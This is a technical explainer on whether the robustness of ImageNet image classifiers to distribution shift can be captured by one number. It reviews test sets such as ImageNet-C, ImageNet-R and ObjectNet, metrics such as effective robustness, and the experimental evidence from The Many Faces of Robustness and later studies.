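# Is robustness to distribution shift one number or several? The evidence from vision models

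## What robustness is, how it is scored, and what "one number" could mean

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label, such as "teapot" or "dragonfly", from a fixed list. Developers train it on a large set of labelled images, adjusting its parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. Much robustness research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

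Models are usually tested on images from the same source as their training images. Standard accuracy is accuracy on these test images (papers also call it in-distribution, ID or IID accuracy). In use, classifiers also process images from other sources, with different cameras, places, lighting or styles. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on, and robustness is the ability to cope with that shift. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on a test set with a distribution shift, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

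*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung et al., 2020) defines this formally. Let X be the image and Y its label. Training uses samples from one joint distribution, P_train(X, Y), and testing uses samples from another, P_test(X, Y). Most of the ImageNet test sets aim at a narrower case, covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image stays the same. For example, a test set might show teapots in unfamiliar styles but still label them as teapots. Without that condition, accuracy might fall because the meaning of the labels had changed, not because of a weakness in the model.

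*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or blur, from natural shifts, made by collecting different images and leaving them unaltered. Each synthetically altered image can be compared with its original, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but pose, lighting, background and the habits of the people who chose the images may all change together, and the experimenter often cannot tell which of these changes lowered accuracy.

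### The test sets that recur

Researchers often evaluate ImageNet models on five shifted test sets. One is ImageNetV2, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and giving crowd workers the same instructions. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the resulting 10,000 images, but their ranking hardly changed.

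ImageNet-C is the standard synthetic benchmark. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions to the original test images, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, discarding those that a ResNet-50 (a widely used network) classified correctly, and picking 7,500 by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. They estimate human accuracy on the set at about 90%, while a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, reached around 2%.

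*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of renditions (the "R"), such as paintings, embroideries, toys, tattoos and origami, from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so the shift is mostly in texture and style.

To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint assigned at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, only 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in these shared classes. Barbu and colleagues report a performance drop of 40 to 45% on them.

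The size of these drops depends a good deal on how the test set was made, as well as on the model. Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2 from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. Models' average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original in how often workers had picked each image, but rose by 2.1 points on the version with the most often picked images. Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Basart and colleagues, later corrected for statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built and found a drop of only 3.6%. ImageNet-A is a more extreme case, because its makers chose images that one particular network got wrong. Djolonga and colleagues point out that ObjectNet's cluttered scenes can make the right label unclear, although Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for doubtful labels.

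Accuracy also depends on which classes are tested. A ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes but only 7.9% on the 200 that ImageNet-R uses. A fair comparison therefore uses standard accuracy on the same classes as the shifted test set.

### Shifted accuracy, the gap and corruption error

The simplest score is shifted accuracy, which Djolonga and colleagues describe as the usual choice. A common alternative is the gap, which is standard accuracy minus shifted accuracy. Basart and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 just mentioned had an error rate of 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 points.

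A model can have a small gap because it does badly on ordinary images. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, has no gap. Basart and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images with small distortions computed to fool the network. Its gap was only 43.5 points, but its error rate was worse on both the ordinary images (25.1%) and the renditions (68.6%).

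ImageNet-C has a score of its own, mean corruption error or mCE. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)]

Here E(s,c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. The mCE is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

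ResNet-50 may make fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images because it is more accurate in general, not because it is more robust. Its error rate on clean images is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. They call the change in relative mCE from AlexNet to ResNet negligible, and in their plot the later networks score somewhat worse.

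### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. Model A has a standard accuracy of 0.80 and a shifted accuracy of 0.75, while model B has 0.90 and 0.76. B is one point ahead on shifted accuracy, but A has a much smaller gap between the two accuracies, 5 points against 14. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust because B's shifted accuracy, though higher, is less than one should expect given its standard accuracy.

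Making "less than one should expect" exact requires a baseline. Let acc₁(f) be the standard accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) its shifted accuracy. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x typically have. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

An ordinary model has ρ near zero, and a positive value means higher shifted accuracy than the model's standard accuracy would account for. In the example, A's effective robustness exceeds B's by β(0.90) − β(0.80) − 0.01. A therefore wins whenever the baseline rises by more than one point between those two accuracies. On ImageNetV2 it rises by far more. Recht and colleagues fitted the line

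new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

to the models they tested. If the two imaginary models had produced their results on that test set, the scores would be as follows (the line needs a slight extension, since the best real model stood at 0.83).

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Shifted accuracy on the line | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.686 | +0.064 |
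| Model B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.797 | −0.037 |

Effective robustness does not remove every trap that the gap has. A change to a model can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, and nobody would want such a change. Taori and colleagues add a companion measure for interventions, meaning changes to training or architecture intended to raise robustness. If f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it, relative robustness is

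τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a τ of −4.7 points on ImageNet-R, regardless of the baseline. Taori and colleagues require a useful intervention to have both ρ and τ above zero.

### Fitting the baseline

To find β for a given shift, Taori and colleagues take only what they call standard models: 78 networks trained on the normal ImageNet training set, with no special attention to robustness. They convert both accuracies of each model to the logit scale,

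logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and fit a straight line there. Mapped back to ordinary accuracies, the line gives β. It is the accuracy line on which many models turn out to fall.

One reason to stretch the scale is that a straight line on ordinary axes can predict accuracies outside the range from 0 to 1. The unstretched ImageNetV2 line above, for example, assigns a negative accuracy to any model below about 18%. Another reason is that the same gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a model's errors when its accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. On the logit scale, the first step is 0.20 long and the second is 0.75. Taori and colleagues also justify the logit scale empirically, because it produced the best linear fits.

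Other papers use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stretches the two ends in much the same way, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports substantially more precise linear trends with either. Recht and colleagues offer a small model of why a line might appear. Suppose every image has a difficulty d, every classifier j has a single skill s_j, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s_j − d). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set works out to

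Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale this is (s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. Results on any two test sets are therefore linear functions of each other, with a slope that depends only on the spread of difficulties in each set. If one test set is harder but has the same spread, the line moves down and its slope stays at 1. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this for the true explanation, but it is a useful illustration of a case in which one number per model is enough.

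How much a straight-line fit shows is debatable. For the ImageNetV2 data, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that a straight line has an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.988 on ordinary axes and about 0.997 on probit axes. A line with one bend fits the data on ordinary axes as well as a straight line does on probit axes, and the paper suggests that the good probit fit may be a coincidence.

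On some shifts, the relation between standard and shifted accuracy is not a straight line even on probit axes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a curved relation on datasets with spurious correlations, which are features that accompany a class without being part of it, such as green pasture in photos of cows. ImageNet-A has a sharp knee at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to filter its images. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the knee, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two separate lines. Close to the knee, a small change in the fit changes β by several points, which also changes every model's ρ. Effective robustness therefore depends on the models chosen for comparison and the curve fitted to them.

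### Three claims under one phrase

People who treat robustness as one number may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not refute another.

Claim (a), stated strictly, is that some shifted test set ranks models in the same order as every other shifted test set, so it can stand in for the others. Anyone who reports an ImageNet-C score as a model's "robustness" relies on something like this. Close agreement between the rankings on different test sets would support the claim, especially if it held for models with interventions. Agreement across a mix of weak and strong models is little evidence, because the strong ones will do better on every test set simply by being better classifiers. An intervention that clearly raised accuracy on one shifted test set but left accuracy on another unchanged or lower would count against the claim.

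Claim (b) is that standard accuracy determines accuracy under every shift. Each shift may have its own baseline β, steep or shallow, but every model lies on it, so ρ is zero for all models on all shifts. Basart and colleagues test this hypothesis as "Only IID Accuracy Matters". It would still be true if all models lost 40 points on ObjectNet, as long as models with equal standard accuracy lost the same amount. Finding that models of very different design and training lie on the baseline for one shift after another would support the claim. Models that reliably lie off the baseline would count against it. With 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for a single accuracy at up to one point either way, so one model with a ρ of half a point is not enough to reject the claim.

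Claim (c) is that only one quantity besides standard accuracy, r(f), is needed to order models on all shifts. After accounting for standard accuracy, a model with a higher r has a higher ρ on every shift. If this is right, models with high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 should also have it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and the values of ρ on different shifts should correlate strongly. Correlations near zero would count against the claim, and negative correlations would be stronger evidence against it. Since ρ depends on the fitted baseline, a poor fit on one of the test sets could make a real correlation look weaker.

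Claim (b) implies (a), because if standard accuracy determines accuracy under every shift, any shifted test set on which accuracy rises with standard accuracy can stand in for the rest. The reverse does not hold, because a model's results on all the shifted test sets might agree with one another but not with its result on the ordinary test set. All three claims would be undermined if two models had the same standard accuracy but one was clearly better on ImageNet-R and the other clearly better on ObjectNet. Neither standard accuracy, nor any single test set, nor any single further quantity could then rank the two models correctly for both shifts. Reversals of this kind, between models matched for standard accuracy and by margins larger than sampling error, are the strongest evidence to look for against the claims.

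The multivariate hypothesis is the best-known denial that one number is enough. In the August 2020 version of their paper, Basart and colleagues state it as "there is not a single scalar model property that wholly governs natural model robustness". This contradicts (b), under which standard accuracy would be such a property. For natural shifts, it also contradicts (a), under which accuracy on the stand-in test set would be one. Read literally, the hypothesis is compatible with (c), which uses two numbers, standard accuracy and one further quantity. But Basart and colleagues evidently have more than two in mind, since they call for evaluation on many distribution shifts, with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as a minimum for ImageNet models. Such an evaluation produces a robustness profile, which reports a model's results on several shifts separately instead of merging them into one score.

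The word "wholly" makes the multivariate hypothesis easy to satisfy. If a single property accounted for 99% of the differences between models, the hypothesis would still be true, but someone choosing a classifier could safely ignore it. It is harder to establish how much variation the best single number leaves unexplained, and whether that is enough to change which model one would pick.

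## Training experiments: the same methods tried on several kinds of shift

A training experiment changes one thing about a network's design or training and compares the two versions on several shifted test sets. Because the experimenter decides what differs, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models that differ in many ways. If robustness were a single quantity, whichever of two methods helped more on one shift, such as noisy photographs, would also help more on every other, such as paintings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tests this by trying four families of methods on ImageNet-R and several other test sets built for the purpose.

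### Seven hypotheses

The August 2020 version of the paper starts from seven hypotheses in earlier work, some of which conflict. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a University of Chicago thesis by one of the paper's authors, repeats them almost word for word. Four are about methods:

- Larger models: increasing a model's size improves robustness.
- Self-attention: adding layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image improves robustness.
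- Diverse data augmentation: training on copies of the images altered in many different ways improves robustness.
- Pretraining: training first on a larger and more varied dataset improves robustness.

The other three are about robustness itself:

- Texture bias: convolutional networks, the type to which ResNets belong, lean too heavily on texture, and this harms their robustness.
- Only IID accuracy matters: standard accuracy entirely determines robustness to natural shifts.
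- Synthetic ⇏ Natural: methods that help on synthetic shifts, diverse augmentation included, do not help on natural ones. (The arrow is struck through, so the name reads "synthetic does not imply natural".)

The hypothesis "Only IID accuracy matters" is claim (b) limited to natural shifts. Basart and colleagues attribute it to Taori and colleagues, who they say also proposed "Synthetic ⇏ Natural", the hypothesis that methods for improving robustness to synthetic shifts don't help with natural ones.

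The existing test sets could not settle these disputes. Researchers had first studied texture bias with synthetic distortions, so anyone who believed that robustness to synthetic shifts does not imply robustness to natural ones could set their results aside. In the natural test sets, too many things changed at once to isolate a cause.

### How the test sets were built

For ImageNet-R, Basart and colleagues searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Crowd workers picked out the correct images through a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset. It is limited to 200 classes because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are hard to find, and because few annotators could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon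 Norfolk terrier.

StreetView StoreFronts consists of shopfronts cropped from Google StreetView, in 20 classes such as bakery, bank and car wash. An object detector located the shopfronts, and machine-learning models together with human annotators gave each one the label of its Google Maps business listing. The 200,000 training images were all taken in the United States, Mexico or Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set matches the training images in country, year and camera. Four other test sets, of up to 10,000 images each, change only one of these. One uses an older camera, one uses images from 2017, one uses images from 2018, and one uses images from France.

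DeepFashion Remixed applies the same idea to photographs of clothes, using annotations from the existing DeepFashion2 dataset. In the 48,000 training images, the garment is of medium size in the frame, moderately hidden by other things, seen from the side or back, and not zoomed in on. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions, so that the garment is small or large, slightly or heavily hidden, seen from the front or not worn by anyone, or shown at medium or large zoom. An image may show several garments, so the model predicts whether each of 13 clothing types is present. Performance is measured by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the model scores images that contain a garment type above images that don't. Basart averages it over the 13 types, weighted by how common they are.

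A fourth collection, Real Blurry Images, holds 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from Flickr and serves mainly as a check on ImageNet-C's artificial blur.

### The methods, and how DeepAugment works

Basart and colleagues modify a ResNet-50 in most of their experiments. They test the effect of size by comparing the ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which has 60 million parameters instead of 25.5 million. They test self-attention by adding one of two modules, CBAM or SE. They test pretraining with ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times the usual training data, in some 21,000 classes.

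*The Many Faces of Robustness* tests three diverse augmentations. Style Transfer repaints training images in the styles of artworks. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours, and mixes the results. The paper introduces the third, DeepAugment. For contrast, it also tests two narrower methods, Speckle Noise (random multiplicative noise on each pixel) and adversarial training.

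DeepAugment distorts training images by passing each one through a damaged network that outputs another image. Basart and colleagues use two such networks, an autoencoder called CAE, made for compressing images, and EDSR, made for increasing their resolution. They apply randomly chosen operations to the network's weights, such as setting some to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them, and distort the signals between layers in similar ways as the image passes through. A teapot, for example, is still recognisable in the output, but with colours, edges and textures that no ordinary filter would produce. In their pseudocode, each image has a 5% chance of getting a fresh set of damaged weights, so about twenty images share one set on average, while the signal distortions change for every image. The classifier then trains on the original images and one distorted copy of the dataset from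 each network, which triples the number of training images.

Training on the originals plus the CAE copy gives an ImageNet-R error of 58.5%, compared with 60.3% for the originals plus the EDSR copy and 57.8% for the originals plus both. The Noise2Net variant replaces the two networks with small ones that have random, untrained weights, and it does just as well (57.6%). What the image networks learned in training therefore seems to matter little. Combining CAE, EDSR and Noise2Net lowers the error to 56.0%, which suggests that variety helps.

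### Results on the ImageNet test sets

The table below gives the results for ResNet-50 and its modifications, in per cent except mCE. ImageNet-200 is the ordinary ImageNet test set restricted to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Higher is better on ImageNet-A, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Model | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
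| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 2.2 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 11.4 |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 6.9 |
| + adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 1.7 |
| + Speckle Noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 68.3 | not given |
| + Style Transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
| + AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 3.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 3.5 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 3.9 |
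| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 6.1 |

On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix reduces error by 10.7 percentage points, while pretraining on ten times the data reduces it by 1.1 and self-attention by 0.7. A much larger pretraining run on Instagram photographs did far better, but Instagram contains many renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that model. Adversarial training, as described earlier, narrows the gap but raises the error. It also does badly on ImageNet-C, where the adversarially trained network makes more errors than AlexNet on the contrast corruption.

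Four of these models have nearly the same standard accuracy, with ImageNet-200 errors between 6.8% and 7.1%. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-152 and the AugMix model have error rates of about 59%, but the pretrained and self-attention models are at about 63%. With 30,000 images, sampling error is only about 0.6 points either way. For this shift at least, claim (b) is wrong that standard accuracy determines shifted accuracy.

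Style Transfer's good result on ImageNet-R may come partly from making the training data more like the test data. The method repaints photographs as artworks, and ImageNet-R consists partly of paintings. The gains from AugMix and DeepAugment are more convincing evidence of a general effect because these methods do not imitate any particular kind of rendition.

The two best models are the same on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and so are the three worst, but the five in the middle are in a different order. The pretrained network is better than ResNet-152 on ImageNet-C (65.8 against 69.3) but worse on ImageNet-R (62.8% against 58.7%). Style Transfer and Speckle Noise are within a point of each other on ImageNet-C but 3.6 points apart on ImageNet-R.

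### Results on shopfronts and clothes

Basart and colleagues could compare only augmentations on the shopfronts, because they were allowed to keep each version of the dataset for just 30 days. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | + AugMix | + Speckle Noise | + Style Transfer | + DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
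| Older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| Year 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Year 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 59.1 |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affects the error, and Basart and colleagues found no consistent visible sign of either change in the pictures. Moving to French shopfronts doubles the error, and no augmentation makes much difference. AugMix does best, but its error is only 1.3 points lower than the plain network's, which is barely more than sampling error. DeepAugment lowers the error by 6.1 points on ImageNet-R but raises it by 2.4 points on the French shopfronts.

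Basart and colleagues suggest two explanations. Augmentation may mostly correct models' reliance on texture, which would help with embroidery but not with unfamiliar shop architecture. Or the existing augmentations may be too mild to imitate such a high-level change.

DeepAugment also raises error on the standard shopfront test set by 3.3 points, although it slightly lowers error on the standard ImageNet-200 test set. This complicates the comparison with ImageNet-R, because the method suits the shopfront dataset poorly even without a shift. The difference between standard and French error stays between 28.6 and 29.5 points for all five models, as expected from claim (b). These results leave open whether DeepAugment fails on the geographic shift or on shopfronts in general.

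On DeepFashion Remixed, average performance under shift follows standard performance even more closely. The plain ResNet-50 has an mAP of 77.6 on the standard test set and an average of 55.1 on the eight shifted ones. ImageNet-21K pretraining gives 80.8 and 58.3, AugMix 80.4 and 57.3, ResNet-152 80.0 and 57.1, and self-attention 77.4 and 55.3. The drop is between 22.1 and 23.4 points for all nine models, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.94. Basart and colleagues conclude that only standard performance seems to matter in this setting.

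The average hides differences between the test sets, however. Pretraining raises the mAP from 50.5 to 63.0 on garments that nobody is wearing, but adds only 3.2 points on the standard test set. Style Transfer has the highest score of all nine models on large garments (76.5) and the lowest on small ones (37.6), where even no augmentation does better (39.4). If robustness were a single quantity, it would not easily produce both the highest and the lowest score for the same model. These differences may be less reliable than they appear, because one test set has only 480 images. It is unclear which one, since the published list gives eight sizes for nine test sets.

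### Could one quantity explain the pluses and minuses?

Basart and colleagues summarise their findings in a table they call highly simplified. A plus means evidence that the method helps, and a minus means no evidence or evidence against.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
| Self-attention | + | + | − | − |
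| Diverse augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | − | − |

They conclude that robustness is more complicated than a single number because no method helps on every kind of shift. Knowing only whether each method helps or hurts on each shift is not enough to support that conclusion.

Suppose that each method m has a single strength, r(m), each test set t has a threshold, θ(t), and a method gets a plus exactly when r(m) > θ(t). Any method that gets a plus on one test set then also gets a plus on every test set with a lower threshold, so the sets of successful methods are nested. The table has this form. No method succeeds on DeepFashion Remixed, two succeed on ImageNet-R, and all four succeed on ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images. All sixteen signs come out right if larger models and augmentation have a strength of 2, self-attention and pretraining have a strength of 1, and the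 thresholds are 0 for ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images, 1.5 for ImageNet-R and 3 for DeepFashion Remixed.

Three of the table's four columns have the same sign all the way down, so only ImageNet-R separates the methods. The pattern would have been nested whatever the ImageNet-R column contained. "No method works everywhere" is compatible with robustness being one quantity, if some shifts are too hard for any method yet tried.

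The plus and minus signs also follow different rules in different columns. On DeepFashion Remixed, pretraining raises the average shifted score by 3.2 points but gets a minus because standard performance rises by the same amount. If the signs were based on raw improvement, larger models, augmentation and pretraining would all get a plus there, and only self-attention, with a gain of 0.2, would keep its minus. The table would still be nested, but ImageNet-R would become the hardest test and DeepFashion Remixed would move to the middle.

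### The ImageNet-A column

The paper's appendix also covers ImageNet-A, where larger models, self-attention and pretraining each get a plus and diverse augmentation gets a minus. This breaks the nesting, because self-attention succeeds on ImageNet-A and fails on ImageNet-R, while augmentation does the reverse. If robustness were one quantity, self-attention would have to be stronger than augmentation to explain the ImageNet-A result and weaker to explain the ImageNet-R result, whatever thresholds were chosen.

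Which method helps more depends on the dataset, in the size of the effects as well as their signs. Self-attention adds 4.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A and 0.7 on ImageNet-R, while DeepAugment with AugMix adds 1.7 and 10.7. The clearest comparison is between pretraining and AugMix, because the two networks have almost the same error (7.0% and 7.1%) on standard ImageNet images from the 200 ImageNet-R classes. The pretrained network is 7.6 points ahead on ImageNet-A, and the AugMix network is 3.9 points ahead on ImageNet-R. This reversal between models with nearly the same standard accuracy is evidence against all three claims.

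The strength of this evidence depends on how ImageNet-A was built. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores near zero by construction, and another network may score higher simply because it makes different mistakes. Self-attention modules and extra layers change the architecture, while augmentation does not. The ImageNet-A results might therefore measure how much a model differs from the ResNet-50 used for filtering rather than how robust it is.

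The appendix contains some evidence against this explanation. Neither ResNet-152 nor ResNeXt-101, both large networks, was used in the filtering. Adding self-attention to ResNet-152 raises its ImageNet-A accuracy from 6.1% to 9.4%. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to ResNeXt-101 raises accuracy only from 10.2% to 11.5%, even though it cuts the mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. So augmentation improves ImageNet-A accuracy only slightly, even for a network that was not used to filter the test set. Pretraining also improves the ResNet-50 more than any other change does, from 2.2% to 11.4%, without adding a layer.

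Differences in standard accuracy may also explain some of the ImageNet-A results. Self-attention lowers the standard error over all 1,000 classes from 23.9% to 22.4%. On the steep part of the ImageNet-A baseline, where accuracy rises by 8 points or more for each point of standard accuracy, that improvement alone would account for at least 12 points, far more than the 4.7 observed. The plus for self-attention may therefore reflect only better standard accuracy. AugMix has almost the same standard error (22.5%) and scores 3.1 points lower on ImageNet-A, but on so steep a slope a mismatch of 0.4 points in standard accuracy would produce that difference. That is about the sampling error with 50,000 test images. The 7.6-point difference between pretraining and AugMix is harder to explain this way because it would need a mismatch of nearly a full point.

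The paper also has evidence for several quantities that does not depend on ImageNet-A. Pretraining and larger models both get a plus on ImageNet-C, so the signs do not show another reversal in ranking. Pretraining is ahead of ResNet-152 by 3.5 points of mCE on ImageNet-C but behind it by 4.1 points on ImageNet-R, and the two have similar error rates on standard ImageNet images of the 200 classes. Nobody filtered either test set against a particular model, and both are so large that sampling error is not a serious worry. This seems to be the best single piece of evidence in the paper that one ranking does not hold for all shifts.

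It is uncertain how far this generalises. The tables give one figure for each method and don't show how much it would vary if the training were repeated from a different random start. Nearly all the networks are ResNets or close relatives. Each family of methods has only a few representatives, so "pretraining" in the table of signs mostly means one pretrained model, and "self-attention" means two kinds of add-on module for a convolutional network. The crossing shows that these models differ in more than one respect, but not how many respects there are or whether they would matter as much for other architectures.

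### The verdicts, and how they changed between versions

Of the three hypotheses about robustness itself, Basart considers texture bias the best supported. Networks do badly on renditions, which have different textures from photographs, and augmentations that scramble texture recover some of the loss. This support is indirect, since even the best augmented ResNet-50 still misclassifies more than half of the renditions, and texture does not explain the results on French shopfronts. The other two hypotheses do not hold universally. Basart rejects "Only IID accuracy matters" as a universal claim but calls standard accuracy a strong predictor. DeepAugment contradicts Synthetic ⇏ Natural by helping on renditions and on naturally blurred photographs, though a few counterexamples do not settle how often synthetic gains carry over.

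The four method hypotheses all survive in a weakened form. Each method helps on some shifts, and none helps on all of them.

The wording of the paper's general conclusion changed between versions. The August 2020 version proposes the multivariate hypothesis by name. The version published in 2021 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, drops the name and the list of seven hypotheses. It is organised around the four families of methods and counts Real Blurry Images as a fourth new dataset. It keeps the finding and, if anything, words it more firmly. Basart and colleagues write that their investigations "show that robustness is not so simple" as a scalar. Basart's thesis, from December 2021, restores the name and the seven hypotheses but uses the more cautious verb "suggest".

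Basart also makes an argument that does not depend on any of the crossings. A single number is reasonable for standard accuracy, he writes, because models with higher ImageNet accuracy reliably do better after further training on other classification tasks. Nobody has shown the same for a single measure of robustness, such as accuracy on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-C. This puts the burden of proof on those who want one number, which seems fair, but it does not refute them.

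In the published paper, Basart and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness" but also recommend testing on several shifts because no single benchmark is enough. These statements are in some tension, though both can be true if ImageNet-C is a good proxy for some shifts, such as natural blur, and a poor one for others, such as a change of country. If the multivariate hypothesis is right, "real-world robustness" is too general a phrase, because a model can be robust to some real-world shifts and not to others.

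### Newer experiments and architectures

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct counter-evidence in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They evaluated 26 methods in more than 100,000 runs and concluded that a method that helps on one distribution shift tends to help on others, even when its inventors designed it for just one. Most runs used a ResNet-18 and small images with known attributes, such as images of coloured shapes or faces. Jeon and colleagues created three kinds of shift by choosing which images went into training. In the first, an attribute correlates with the label, for example when nearly all squares are red. In the second, some attribute values are rare, and in the third, some are missing. The test images are evenly balanced in every case.

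"Several shifts" means something different here than in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The distribution of the test images stays the same, and the training images fail to represent it in different ways. A method's effect may well be more consistent across such shifts than across noise, embroidery and French shopfronts. Jeon and colleagues also report that all the augmentations improved ResNet-18 when there was no shift. Much of the consistency may therefore come from augmentation improving classifiers in general, which fits claim (b) as well as it fits the idea that robustness is a single property.

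The results on less controlled data are also less consistent than the headline finding. On the controlled datasets, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch averages 62.4%, and the four augmentation methods average 69.8%. On three real-world collections (wildlife cameras, satellite images and tumour slides), the plain ResNet-18 averages 53.9% and the augmentation methods average 51.2%, with all four below the plain network. The augmentation methods average higher on both kinds of data only when the networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with 83.7% against 81.5% on the controlled datasets and 68.3% against 61.6% on the real-world ones. So whether augmentation helps depends on the dataset, much as it did for DeepAugment on ImageNet and on shopfronts.

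*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) analyses augmentation theoretically and tests it on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual domain. According to the theory, an augmentation helps if it produces many altered images close to each original. Every method that did so beat plain training in overall robustness. AugMix, which densely covers the area around each original on two of the smaller datasets, was among the best on those two. A shared mechanism like this would explain why augmentation helps on several shifts at once. But overall robustness summarises several tests, so the method that scores highest overall may not score highest on each test.

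For current architectures, the closest thing to a repetition is a comparison of existing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 publicly available models and formed groups that differ mainly in one design choice. It divides accuracy on shifted data by standard accuracy, so a score of 1 means no loss. One score uses ImageNet-C, and another, called OOD robustness, combines ImageNet-R with sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes.

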